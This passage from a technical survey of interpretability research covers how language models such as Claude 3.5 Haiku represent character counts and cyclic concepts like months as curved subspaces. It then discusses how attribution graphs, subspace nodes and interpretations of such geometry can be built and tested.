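which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. For ε = 8, it peaks at 42 characters in a 50-character line and at 72 in an 80-character line, so one rotation serves every width. Additional circles, each rotated by its own angle, make the peak sharper. Not every rippled curve allows this. The curves from the simulation generally have no linear map that slides the curve along itself, but the sines and cosines do.

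The weights of certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, match this description. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width are most similar when count and width are equal, but even then the similarity is only about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity reaches nearly 1, and the best match moves to counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no structure. Ringing remains in the scores, but converting them into attention weights strongly suppresses the smaller scores relative to the largest.

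One boundary head can't distinguish every count of characters remaining, because its output is almost one-dimensional and takes similar values for 5 and 17. Haiku has sets of about three such heads with different offsets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues examined, one head's output varies most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, another's between 5 and 15, and a third's between 10 and 20. Together their outputs trace a curve in two dimensions on which the counts are evenly spaced. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others.

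### Whether the next word fits

About nine tenths of the way through the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, each along an only slightly bent curve. Adding the two vectors therefore gives roughly a point on a plane, with remaining space on one axis and word length on the other. A straight boundary separates the points where the word is longer than the space, and the text line has to break, from the rest. In the aluminum example, the space is 8 and the word needs 9, so the line breaks.

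Gurnee and colleagues applied the boundary from average activations to real text. The boundary separated positions where the line should break from those where it should not with an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a random break above a random non-break 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's prediction of the next word rather than from the boundary.

This last step is the least complete part of the account. A general solution would shift the probability of every word that doesn't fit on the line to the newline. Haiku doesn't seem to do this, since its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from those on the same text without line breaks. The geometry also doesn't explain how the model handles a next word made of several tokens.

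### Interventions in Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues set the count subspace to zero at one early layer and measured how much worse Haiku predicted the next token. The error rose sharply when the next token was a newline and hardly at all otherwise. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. They repeated the experiment on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining and found the same contrast.

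They also changed the count in the aluminum example. For each new count c, they added μ_c − μ₄₂ to the activation vector, where μ_c is the average vector for count c. They did this at three early layers on the last two tokens, keeping the count at the second-to-last token six characters lower so that the two counts stayed consistent. Changing the vector only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Replacing the average vector for characters remaining also controlled the newline. The averages come from other texts, not from training on the model's answer, so these results avoid the bias of distributed alignment search. Because the fine-grained swaps concern a single prompt, the removals are better evidence that the subspaces matter in general.

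The account also led to a prediction about where the count should fail. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in git diffs, which list changes to code and use "@@" to mark a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the line's length, drew these heads away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a break, which previously had a probability of 0.79. Of 180 two-character strings inserted in the same place, most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it were mostly code symbols and delimiters, and strings that distracted the heads more tended to lower the newline's probability more. Inserting "@@" also disrupted Haiku's judgment when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

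### Reproductions in open models

Haiku's weights aren't public, so researchers have to look for confirmation in other models. For *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested whether several families of open models could predict the line breaks. GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20% of them, while Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64%, and Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matter more than size, since some datasets contain more fixed-width text.

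They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the count. The table gives the best layer, the probe's R² there, and the share of variation among the average vectors that three principal components capture.

| Model | Best layer | R² | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
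| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The low-dimensional curve therefore recurs, but it appears later than in Haiku, where the probe already worked well after the second layer, and three dimensions hold nearly all of it instead of six. In the first two components, the counts complete one turn in about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, which Sinii and Balagansky note is close to the line width. This is weak evidence of a counting mechanism, because GPT-2 mostly fails the task but has a fitted period of 177, and PCA often turns a smooth path over a fixed range into this kind of arc. Testing text with several line widths would show whether the period follows the width.

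Public sparse autoencoders for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 contain atoms with hill-shaped responses, and the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive atoms cover almost the whole line. The automatic labels for these atoms often sound plausible but miss the counting role, because the passages that activate such an atom may share only a position in the line and not any words. The Anthropic researchers had the same difficulty reading such passages themselves. They saw dozens of atoms that seemed vaguely related to newlines and could tell them apart only after measuring each one's response on text of known width.

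Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the models, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. The model's first predicted line break was off by an average of 13.5 characters. Removing the three main components of the count at layer 5 increased this error sharply at every line width they tested, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had little or no effect.

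They then trained a small add-on to the model's weights to move the average vector for each count onto an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9. Ordinary training also barely changed the helix, whose fit to the ideal shape rose from an R² of 0.69 to 0.73. So Llama needs these three dimensions, but imprecision within them probably causes only a small part of its errors.

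In Gemma 3 4B, searching only for the clearest curve would miss the layers where interventions have the strongest effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22, which agrees with the best probe layer in the table. Interventions on the count subspace had stronger effects in layers 0 to 5, where the plot showed little more than a compressed line.

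They also examined a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Seven of the eight atoms with the cleanest peaks at layer 20 closely followed the response of a single neuron, so for these atoms the division of the line into ranges is present in the model itself and is not a product of dictionary training. Under a looser filter, only 27 of 142 position-sensitive atoms matched a neuron, so the finding doesn't extend to all of them. It also shows that MLP neurons take part in the count, which the account of Haiku doesn't describe because it concentrated on attention heads.

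The comparison by rotation has a close counterpart in Llama 3.1 70B. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked the model for sentences of a given number of words and found three attention heads at layer 18 that respond over different, overlapping ranges of distance from the end. In prompts with several random strings of equal length, the model stored that length in its activation vector at each string's closing delimiter. Replacing these vectors with those from a prompt with shorter strings made the model end its next string at about the shorter length.

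The head's keys for the target length and its queries for the current position both lie on curves. They match best when the position equals the target, with the same ringing as in Haiku. Two of the three heads follow this pattern closely, and the third peaks earlier. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that both models use the same mechanism. Their interventions show where the target length is stored, while their evidence for the rotation comes from comparing vectors. Probes built from the heads' outputs activated strongly on text that included tweets, DNA sequences and the cells of plain-text tables, so the mechanism probably isn't specific to line breaks.

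## Subspaces as nodes in circuit diagrams

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. Its nodes are active atoms, each a single direction, and its arrows show how strongly one atom influenced another. Gurnee and colleagues started their study of character counting with such a graph and later described families of its nodes as curves.

### How the arrows get their numbers

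Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*. MLPs are hard to trace through because many of their neurons each respond to several unrelated things, so the paper replaces them with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a sparse dictionary whose atoms each read the residual stream at one layer and add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An atom's encoder vector determines what activates it, and its decoder vectors determine what it adds. The original model with these atoms in place of its MLPs is called the replacement model. With ten million atoms, it predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on about half of the test prompts.

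That isn't accurate enough for studying one prompt, so they build a local replacement model for each. It adds back whatever the atoms failed to reconstruct, as fixed error terms, and freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Its output then matches the original exactly, and the route from one atom to the next is linear. The arrow from source atom s to target atom t has the strength

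A = a_s · w, with w = e_t · (J d_s)

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s is its decoder vector, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J is the frozen linear map between their locations in the network. If an atom writes to several layers, w has one such term for each layer.

Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions. The source has an activation of 4 and writes along (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the target reads along (0.5, 0.25, 1). If only the residual stream connects them, the weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the arrow's strength is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If another source contributes −0.3, the total is 1.7. With a threshold of 1.5, the target is active, but it would not be without the first source. The strengths of the incoming arrows always add up to the target's value before its threshold is applied.

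Besides atoms, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. They also change atoms in the original model to check whether later activations change as the graph predicts. The influence of one atom on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first. Predictions were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later.

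### A node with coordinates

Now let the source be a block that spans the weekday plane. Its value is a point z_s with two coordinates, and its decoder D_s has two columns. If the target is also a block, its encoder E_t has one row per coordinate, and the weight becomes a matrix:

W = E_t J D_s

The source contributes the vector W z_s, and the contributions still add up to the target's value before selection.

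| | Single direction | Subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the node | one number, never negative | a point with several coordinates |
| Weight of the arrow | a number | a matrix |
| Contribution to the target | a number | a vector |
| Sign of its effect on a given atom | fixed by the weight | depends on the position of the point |

The last row matters even if the target is an ordinary atom. W is then a single row, say (0.9, 0). On the ideal weekday circle, the source contributes 0.90 on Monday, 0.56 on Tuesday and Sunday, −0.20 on Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.81 on Thursday and Friday. These contributions average to zero over the week, although the connection is strong. The arrow would be large and positive in a graph for a prompt about Monday but large and negative in one for Thursday, and neither number alone describes the connection.

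Because the axes within a subspace can be rotated freely, the influence also can't be traced to one coordinate. In the original axes, Monday's contribution of 0.90 comes entirely from the first coordinate. If we rotate the axes by 51.4 degrees, so that Tuesday lies on the first one, Monday becomes (0.62, −0.78) and the row becomes (0.56, −0.70). The total is still 0.90, but 0.35 now comes from the first coordinate and 0.55 from the second. Only quantities that do not change under such rotations are meaningful, such as the total contribution and the singular values of W. Fel and colleagues handle the same problem inside a block by measuring position along principal components instead of the learned axes.

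Pruning requires one number per arrow, even when both ends are blocks. A natural choice is to project each contribution onto the direction of the target's total. These scores add up to the length of the total, which block-sparse autoencoders use to select blocks, but they leave out the direction of each contribution. Suppose one source contributes Tuesday's point (0.62, 0.78) and another contributes (−0.85, 0.19), which moves the total to Wednesday. The scores are 0.62 and 0.38. A source that only strengthened Wednesday by 0.38, without changing the day, would also score 0.38.

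### Edges that turn a subspace

A fixed matrix cannot compute "two days from Tuesday", because the rotation applied to the day depends on the interval, and a matrix only adds the contributions of the day and the interval. Ameisen and colleagues found that this additivity also constrains ordinary atoms. An atom for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its value before the threshold is a part for the first number plus a part for the second, so its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the atom is active for both correct pairs, it must also be active for at least one of the wrong pairs.

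The transcoder therefore learned lookup-table atoms, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and later atoms combine these into sums. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path carries the last digit and others carry the approximate size. Inverting the atoms for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the tens digit unchanged. Linear maps between multidimensional blocks can't do this addition either. Adding two points on a circle gives the angle halfway between them, as in the Pizza algorithm, and no linear map can double that angle for every pair.

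Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replaced the MLP with a set of matrices instead, of which only a few are active on any token:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) · U_t V_t x

The vector e_t and threshold b_t determine whether transform t is active, and U_t V_t is a matrix of limited rank that acts on the activation vector. A transform that is active for "two days" could rotate the weekday plane by 102.9 degrees, whatever the starting day. Seven transforms could cover Engels and colleagues' 49 questions, although nobody has shown that a trained mixture does this.

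In the middle layer of Haiku, with the same number of active units, the smallest mixtures reconstructed the MLP better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer model, they also responded to small changes in the input more like the original MLP than the transcoders did. This is good evidence that matrices suit MLPs better than single directions. The graphs are less convincing so far. Their nodes are still atoms of sparse autoencoders, and each arrow is labeled with the transforms that produced it. Some labels were informative, but many arrows passed through transforms that respond to words like "is". In Haiku, the transforms had ranks from 32 to 512, far above the two dimensions of the plane that represents weekdays. Lindsey and colleagues call the results preliminary.

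As of early December 2026, no published attribution graph appears to use blocks as nodes. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes how a whole colour circle can switch on as one unit, but it covers the representation at one place, not the connections between places. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) still computes one number for each pair of single-direction features, using essentially the formula of Ameisen and colleagues. One obstacle is that the block dictionaries described so far reconstruct activations, whereas an exact graph would need blocks that predict an MLP's output from its input. Even with such blocks, rotations that depend on another node would remain a problem.

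### Merging atoms by hand

The usual workaround is to group related atoms into a supernode and draw the graph between supernodes. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three atoms responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and all three atoms had positive arrows to the same later atoms, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them. The researchers generally want the atoms in a supernode to activate one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign.

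Grouping atoms by decoder direction or by the pattern of arrows did not work well enough to replace judgement. Ameisen and colleagues describe grouping by hand as laborious and likely to lose information. It also makes prompts hard to compare. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no atom was active on all twelve. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automates the grouping. It measures each atom on a set of test prompts, uses thresholds to assign the atom a role, and merges atoms that have the same role.

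Supernodes work better for near-duplicate atoms than for atoms arranged in a circle. A prompt about Tuesday and one about Friday would activate different weekday atoms, so the supernodes in their graphs could have no atoms in common, even though both supernodes describe the same plane. Atoms on opposite sides of the circle can also push a later node in opposite directions, which breaks the same-sign rule. A supernode's total activation measures how strongly the day is present but not which day it is.

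### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues replaced their merged atoms with an explicit geometric model. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, two of the ten count atoms were active on the last word. On a shorter line, other atoms would have been active instead, and the graph would have had different nodes for the same computation.

The difference is greatest where attention compares two quantities. The standard graph omits this comparison because it freezes attention. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, for example, it traced the answer "B" to the option's label but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. An attention score depends on the product of a query and a key, so tracing it requires a weight for each pair of query and key atoms. If ten atoms cover the character count and ten more cover the line width, there are 100 weights. In the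 geometric description, a single matrix makes the same comparison by rotating one curve onto the other.

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a complexity tax. They consider the description in terms of atoms true, and finding it automatically a real achievement, but they think it is needlessly complicated when the atoms cover a curve. Their alternative required them to know which quantity the curve represents, which is easy for a character count but difficult for a vague concept, and it took a lot of researchers' time. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as planning the word "aluminum", they relied on atoms alone. Their case that geometry simplifies a graph is strong for counting, but it rests on one task with known numerical variables.

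### Reading circuits from the weights

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. To get a general diagram, Ameisen and colleagues computed virtual weights, which measure how strongly a source's decoder vectors line up with a target's encoder vector, regardless of the prompt. Many of the large weights turned out to be meaningless. Millions of atoms share one residual stream, so the vectors of atoms that are never active together can still overlap, a problem called weight interference. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that even a perfect set of features would have this problem, because the weights between features must themselves be in superposition.

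Ameisen and colleagues reduced the interference by multiplying each virtual weight V by a measure of joint activity:

V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over many texts. For an atom that promotes names of games, this removed many unrelated connections. However, it also made some tiny weights look important, and it handles inhibition badly, since an atom that reliably silences another is rarely active with it. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* builds the restriction into training, so that each atom has a small set of inputs that is the same for every prompt. These nodes are single directions as well.

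Huang and Hahn propose using their orthogonal subspaces as the nodes. Because the subspaces are perpendicular and fill the whole space, a head's reading can be divided among them exactly. If P_s holds the axes of subspace s, the share of a head's query matrix W_Q that reads from it is

‖W_Q P_s‖² / ‖W_Q‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The shares add up to 100%. The same calculation works for keys and values, and for what the output matrix W_O writes. The arrow through the head, from subspace s to subspace t, is the matrix P_tᵀ W_O W_V P_s. GPT-2's layer 4 would have 11 nodes instead of thousands of atoms, and the diagram would be the same for every prompt and token position.

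Chance overlap would remain a problem. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a 64-dimensional subspace would account for about 8% of what a head with random weights reads. The formula also ignores how much the activations vary in each subspace. A complete circuit would have to link the separate partitions that NDM learns at different layers and account for MLPs, whose neurons can combine several subspaces nonlinearly.

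Huang and Hahn have not built a circuit with subspaces as nodes. Their subspace swaps support the choice of nodes but don't test the connections between them. They say the current partitions may not be good enough to build such a circuit.

There is some evidence from attention heads that the arrows between nodes can be read from weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the 64-dimensional subspace that each GPT-2 head writes to with the subspaces that later heads read from. The measure sums the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. It is 64 if the subspaces coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and about 5.3 on average if they are random.

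For queries and keys, the strongest links included known ones, such as the link between a head that marks the repeated name in "Mary and John" sentences and the heads that copy the other name. For values, only one of the top 20 links joined two heads with known roles, so the weights seem to reveal more about where heads attend than about what they pass on. The ranking of the strongest links also depends on the measure. Across all pairs, the scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with those of an older method, but among the pairs that either method ranked in its top 3%, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19.

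The nodes in that diagram are whole heads, but a single computation can be spread over several. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of parts that each read one direction and write one direction. Training favours parts that can be removed on most inputs without changing the output, even when an adversary picks which of the unneeded parts to remove. The parts in attention layers typically spanned several heads. One query part, active on certain forms of verbs like "is", worked with a key part to detect the word "it" before the verb.

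Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs from these parts, so circuits made from weights exist for a small language model. Each node has a one-dimensional input and a one-dimensional output, so a computation on a plane would need at least two nodes. The team developed a way to cluster parts into larger components but rarely used it because the individual parts were usually interpretable.

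## What an interpretation of a subspace has to state

A short label is often enough for a single direction, because only the strength varies along it. If an atom's label is "mentions of food" and its coefficient is high, a reader knows what the activation vector contains. In a subspace the position varies too, and a short label doesn't describe it. Labeling the six-atom GPT-2 block for days, months, years and seasons "words about time" would be correct, but it wouldn't help a reader tell the point for Tuesday from the point for 1987.

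Two subspaces can also have the same label but encode different things. GPT-J's number helix contains a period-10 circle, which encodes the units digit, and a period-100 circle, which encodes approximate size. Both are active on the same numbers, so a researcher labeling them from the activating passages would call both "numbers".

Several short labels don't solve the problem either. Peng and colleagues rebuilt a curve of dates from the strengths of twelve month-related atoms. Each atom could have its own label, but an interpretation would still have to describe how the strengths vary together, because that relation contains the calendar order.

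A full interpretation of a subspace states six things, illustrated here with the period-10 circle:

1. When the subspace is active: on tokens that are whole numbers.
2. Which quantity its points encode: the units digit.
3. The map from values to points: the number a lies at 36a degrees.
4. What distance between points means: the number of steps around the ten digits, so 9 is as close to 0 as to 8.
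5. Which coordinates describe a point, and why: the angle, measured from the point for 0. Starting at 0 is a convention.
6. Which later computations read the subspace: the MLPs that build the sum.

For a single direction, most of these are trivial. The quantity is the strength, the map is multiplication, and there is only one coordinate.

### Rotation freedom

Suppose two researchers each train a block dictionary on the same model, and both find a plane in which the months lie 30 degrees apart around a circle. The only difference between their dictionaries is that the second researcher's axes in that plane are rotated by 60 degrees.

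| Month | First researcher's coordinates | Second researcher's coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| January | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.50, −0.87) |
| April | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| July | (−1.00, 0.00) | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| October | (0.00, −1.00) | (−0.87, −0.50) |

Each researcher labels the first coordinate by finding the month where it is largest. The first finds January and writes "midwinter", and the second finds March and writes "early spring". Neither label describes anything special in the network, because the second researcher's atoms are rotated by the same angle and both dictionaries rebuild the same activation vectors. The distance from January to April is 1.41 in both columns. Distances, lengths and the angles between points don't depend on the choice of axes, but the value of a single coordinate does.

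Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out a larger freedom. If a linear layer W reads the activation vector h, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix D. D could double the length of the January–July axis, which would put January twice as far from July as April is from October. Cain applied such maps to two small image classifiers. Their predictions did not change, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. About eight of each vector's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

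A transformer allows less freedom here because it rescales each activation vector by its length before every layer, and a stretch changes lengths while a rotation doesn't. Anyone who interprets distance still has to say which coordinates they measured it in. Cain treats whitening as one of many possible choices.

### Presence and position

Fel and colleagues propose reading two things from every active block. The length of its coordinate vector, ‖z_g‖, measures how strongly the concept is present, as the coefficient of an ordinary atom does. To get the second, the position, they collect the block's contributions to the reconstruction, D_g z_g, from all the tokens on which the block is active, and apply PCA to these points. The position is the block's contribution expressed along the principal components. Rotated versions of the same block give the same components, so the position doesn't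 depend on which axes were learned.

For images, they show the length as a heat map in one colour, and the first three position coordinates as amounts of red, green and blue. The hue of an image patch then indicates its position in the block. In a block for rabbit faces, the nose and the eyes had different hues. In another block, images they generated for points along a path changed smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets.

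If points lie evenly around a circle, their variance is the same in every direction in the circle's plane, so PCA does not determine a unique pair of axes. The choice of axes for an ideal month circle is therefore a convention, such as putting January at 0 degrees.

The other gap is that length doesn't always mean presence. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun, and the length of one block followed the brightness of the scene. In that block, length is part of the value. In the character-counting subspace, Gurnee and colleagues take the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate of the count, and the length of the projection as its confidence in that estimate. A researcher interpreting a subspace therefore has to state what length means in it. The position coordinates also grow with length, so anyone who wants position alone must divide them by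 the length.

### Cosine similarity and distance along the manifold

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a theory of what distance can mean. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the values are the days of the year, and the distance is the number of days between two dates, going the shorter way round. The theory makes two assumptions:

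- Each value corresponds to one point of length one in activation space, and this map is continuous and reversible. The points then form a shape with the same topology as the values, so a cycle becomes a loop and an interval becomes a curve with two ends.
- For nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them, and falls as d grows. To a first approximation it is 1 − k·d² for some positive number k.

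Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. Substituting c = 1 − k·d² gives a distance of √(2k)·d, so a small step of size d between values produces a proportional step in activation space. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem that any path along the manifold is √(2k) times as long as the matching path between values.

On the ideal month circle, k is 0.137 if d counts months, so each month adds 0.52 to the path length. January and April are 1.57 apart along the circle and 1.41 apart in a straight line, while January and July are 3.14 and 2 apart. The assumption applies only to nearby values, so the theorem also covers rippled curves, where cosine similarity can rise again as values get farther apart.

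Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colour names and dates in an OpenAI embedding model, and on twentieth-century years in GPT-2. They estimated distances along each manifold by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. For dates, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the distance in days. For colours, the fit to a circle of hues was weaker.

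The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were too far apart for the distances to match the number of years between them. Modell and colleagues improved the fit to a correlation of 0.99 by replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

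The logarithmic scale is plausible, since people write more about recent years, but 0.99 overstates the evidence for it because Modell and colleagues chose it after the plain scale had failed. Any curve that doesn't cross itself also fits perfectly if the distance between values is defined as the distance along the curve, so the theory is testable only if a researcher fixes the distance in advance. A model released in 2024 would provide such a test, because the constant in the formula should be about 2024 for that model.

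The results also depend on some manual work. For the embedding model, Modell and colleagues had to reduce the activations to a few principal components before the distances fitted, and they noted that the discarded components often contained clear structure too. Their nearest-neighbour links sometimes cut across a manifold, and they often had to remove such links by hand. It is also hard to think of a distance to test for a concept like emotion.

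### Learning the map with a supervised probe

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, developed a method for estimating the map from values to points. A researcher needs activation vectors x with known concept values z, such as the titles of songs and their release years. The method assumes that

x = φ(z) + other content, with φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

where each u is a direction and each f is a function of the value. For an ideal month circle, f₁ and f₂ would be a cosine and a sine of the time of year. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year itself. The Manifold Probe also has to find the target:

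1. Find the function f₁, with mean 0 and variance 1, that a linear reading of x predicts best. A penalty keeps the function smooth.
2. Regress x on f₁(z) to find the direction u₁.
3. Repeat for f₂, which has to be uncorrelated with f₁, and continue until the new functions are no longer predictable on held-out data.

Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. For release dates, the best-predicted function was almost exactly the year. For places, it was easier to predict from the activations than latitude or longitude, which earlier work had used as targets.

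The functions are determined only up to a rotation, so Modell needed a criterion for choosing axes. He used Varimax, a rotation that makes each function close to zero for as many values as possible. After rotation, five time functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of 32 place functions each picked out a single state. These coordinates are easy to describe because Varimax selects them for that property, so they may not be the ones the model uses. The decade functions were also only moderately predictable, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out titles.

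To check whether the model uses the time curve, Modell added the vector for a target year to the activation at the end of a title, then asked the model for the release date. The interventions raised the probability of years near the target. They worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out, and had no effect from about layer 20 onward. Their success also depended heavily on the target year.

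The weakest assumption is that the concept value is independent of the other content in x. Songs from the 1950s differ from songs from the 2010s in style, vocabulary and performers, so the fitted curve may reflect these differences as well as the date. For the largest models, the method also needs either tens of thousands of examples or a preliminary PCA.

A simpler option is to train one probe per value. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) did this for the mean of a Gaussian distribution, with nine probes for values from 300 to 700. Neighbouring probes had similar directions, and each worked well only on nearby values. How quickly performance fell with distance estimates how finely the model separates the values.

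### Reading individual points

A researcher who doesn't know which quantity to look for can start from a single activation vector z and ask which inputs produce activations near it. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) define the preimage of z as the set of all inputs whose activations lie within a distance ε of z. The information in z is exactly what these inputs have in common. To find them, Huang and colleagues train a small decoder to generate candidate inputs from z, then run each candidate through the original model to check that it belongs to the set.

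The demonstration used a two-layer transformer that counts how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one example, the letter "g" occurred three times. Before the first layer's MLP, the preimage contained only strings about "g", but some had four. After the MLP, all had exactly three. At the token where the model writes its answer, the count was still three, but the letter could be "c" or "m". The preimages thus showed that the network made the count more precise and then discarded the letter.

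Huang and Hahn's *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* finds preimages for subspaces without a decoder, by accepting any component with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the query. This threshold affects the interpretation. If months and weekdays were each evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring months would have a similarity of 0.87 and neighbouring weekdays 0.62. The preimage of June would then include May and July, while the preimage of Tuesday would contain only Tuesday, and someone could wrongly conclude that the model represents months less precisely than days.

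One preimage shows the content of only one point, so finding the map from points to content requires preimages at many points. Huang and Hahn found that a subspace's meaning sometimes changed when the text contained a particular pattern.

To make a tuning curve, the researcher instead varies a known quantity, such as the time of year, and plots a unit's activity against it. An atom that covers part of a circle has a tuning curve with a single peak. In a block that contains the whole circle, the activation's length stays constant while its coordinates rise and fall in waves. The positions of these waves' peaks depend on the choice of axes, so only the constant length and the shape that the coordinates jointly trace are properties of the block.

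Dalili and Mahdavi tested SASA with a classifier that predicts the family member from a block's coordinates. High accuracy shows that the coordinates identify the month, but it doesn't show that the months are in order, since a classifier would do equally well if the twelve points were shuffled around the circle. A stricter test would fit the angles of eleven months and predict the position of the twelfth.

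### Why automatic labels do worse on blocks

SASA blocks scored slightly lower than ordinary atoms on automatic interpretation, partly because of how the test works. The language model judge predicts only which passages activate a unit, and Dalili and Mahdavi represented a block's activity by the length of its contribution. The test therefore measures only whether a block is active, and a description that gives the order of the months and the position of each one scores no higher than the word "months". Blocks also scored lower because several related families are hard to summarise in one description.

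A fair score would also test whether the description helps a judge predict where activations lie in the subspace. The judge could read the description and three passages, then decide whether the second or third passage's activation lies closer to the first's. This uses only distances, so the answer doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The test would need a control without the description, because a language model could work out that February is closer to March than to August without it. The period-10 circle is a better test case, since 7 lies at the same point as 17 but apart from 8, and the judge could predict this only from a good description. When the score compares six atoms with a six-atom block, it should also allow six short descriptions for the atoms and one longer description for the block.

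### The month circle

The table applies the six requirements to the month circle in language models.

| What to state | Evidence so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| When it is active | One SASA block in Mistral 7B separates month names from other words | Its activity on "may" and "march" as ordinary words |
| Quantity | The month, in calendar order | Whether points between months stand for dates |
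| Map from values to points | Roughly a circle, with a bend in a third dimension | The exact shape of the bend and whether the model uses it |
| Meaning of distance | The gap in the calendar, in embedding models | Whether later layers use distances |
| Coordinates | An angle, with January at 0 degrees by convention | Whether later layers read particular axes |
| Later computations | Writing another month into the plane changes the answer to calendar questions | How the model gets from the circle to a number |

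The quantity is less simple than it looks. Dates form a loop in the OpenAI embedding model, but Llama 3.1 8B doesn't seem to use the space between weekdays, and the same may be true of months. Karkada and colleagues give a reason to expect the distance between two months to reflect the calendar gap, since how often the months occur together in text depends mainly on that gap.

The bend appeared when Modell and colleagues plotted a third principal component for the Mistral activations that Engels and colleagues had shown in two. Storan and colleagues derive saddle-shaped curves, which researchers call "Pringles", from the same calendar symmetry that produces the circle. A third coordinate proportional to cos 2θ, where θ is the time of year as an angle, would give this shape. It would also separate winter and summer from spring and autumn, which no straight line in the plane can do. Modell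 and colleagues suggest that models bend their manifolds so that later layers can compute more functions of a value with a linear map.

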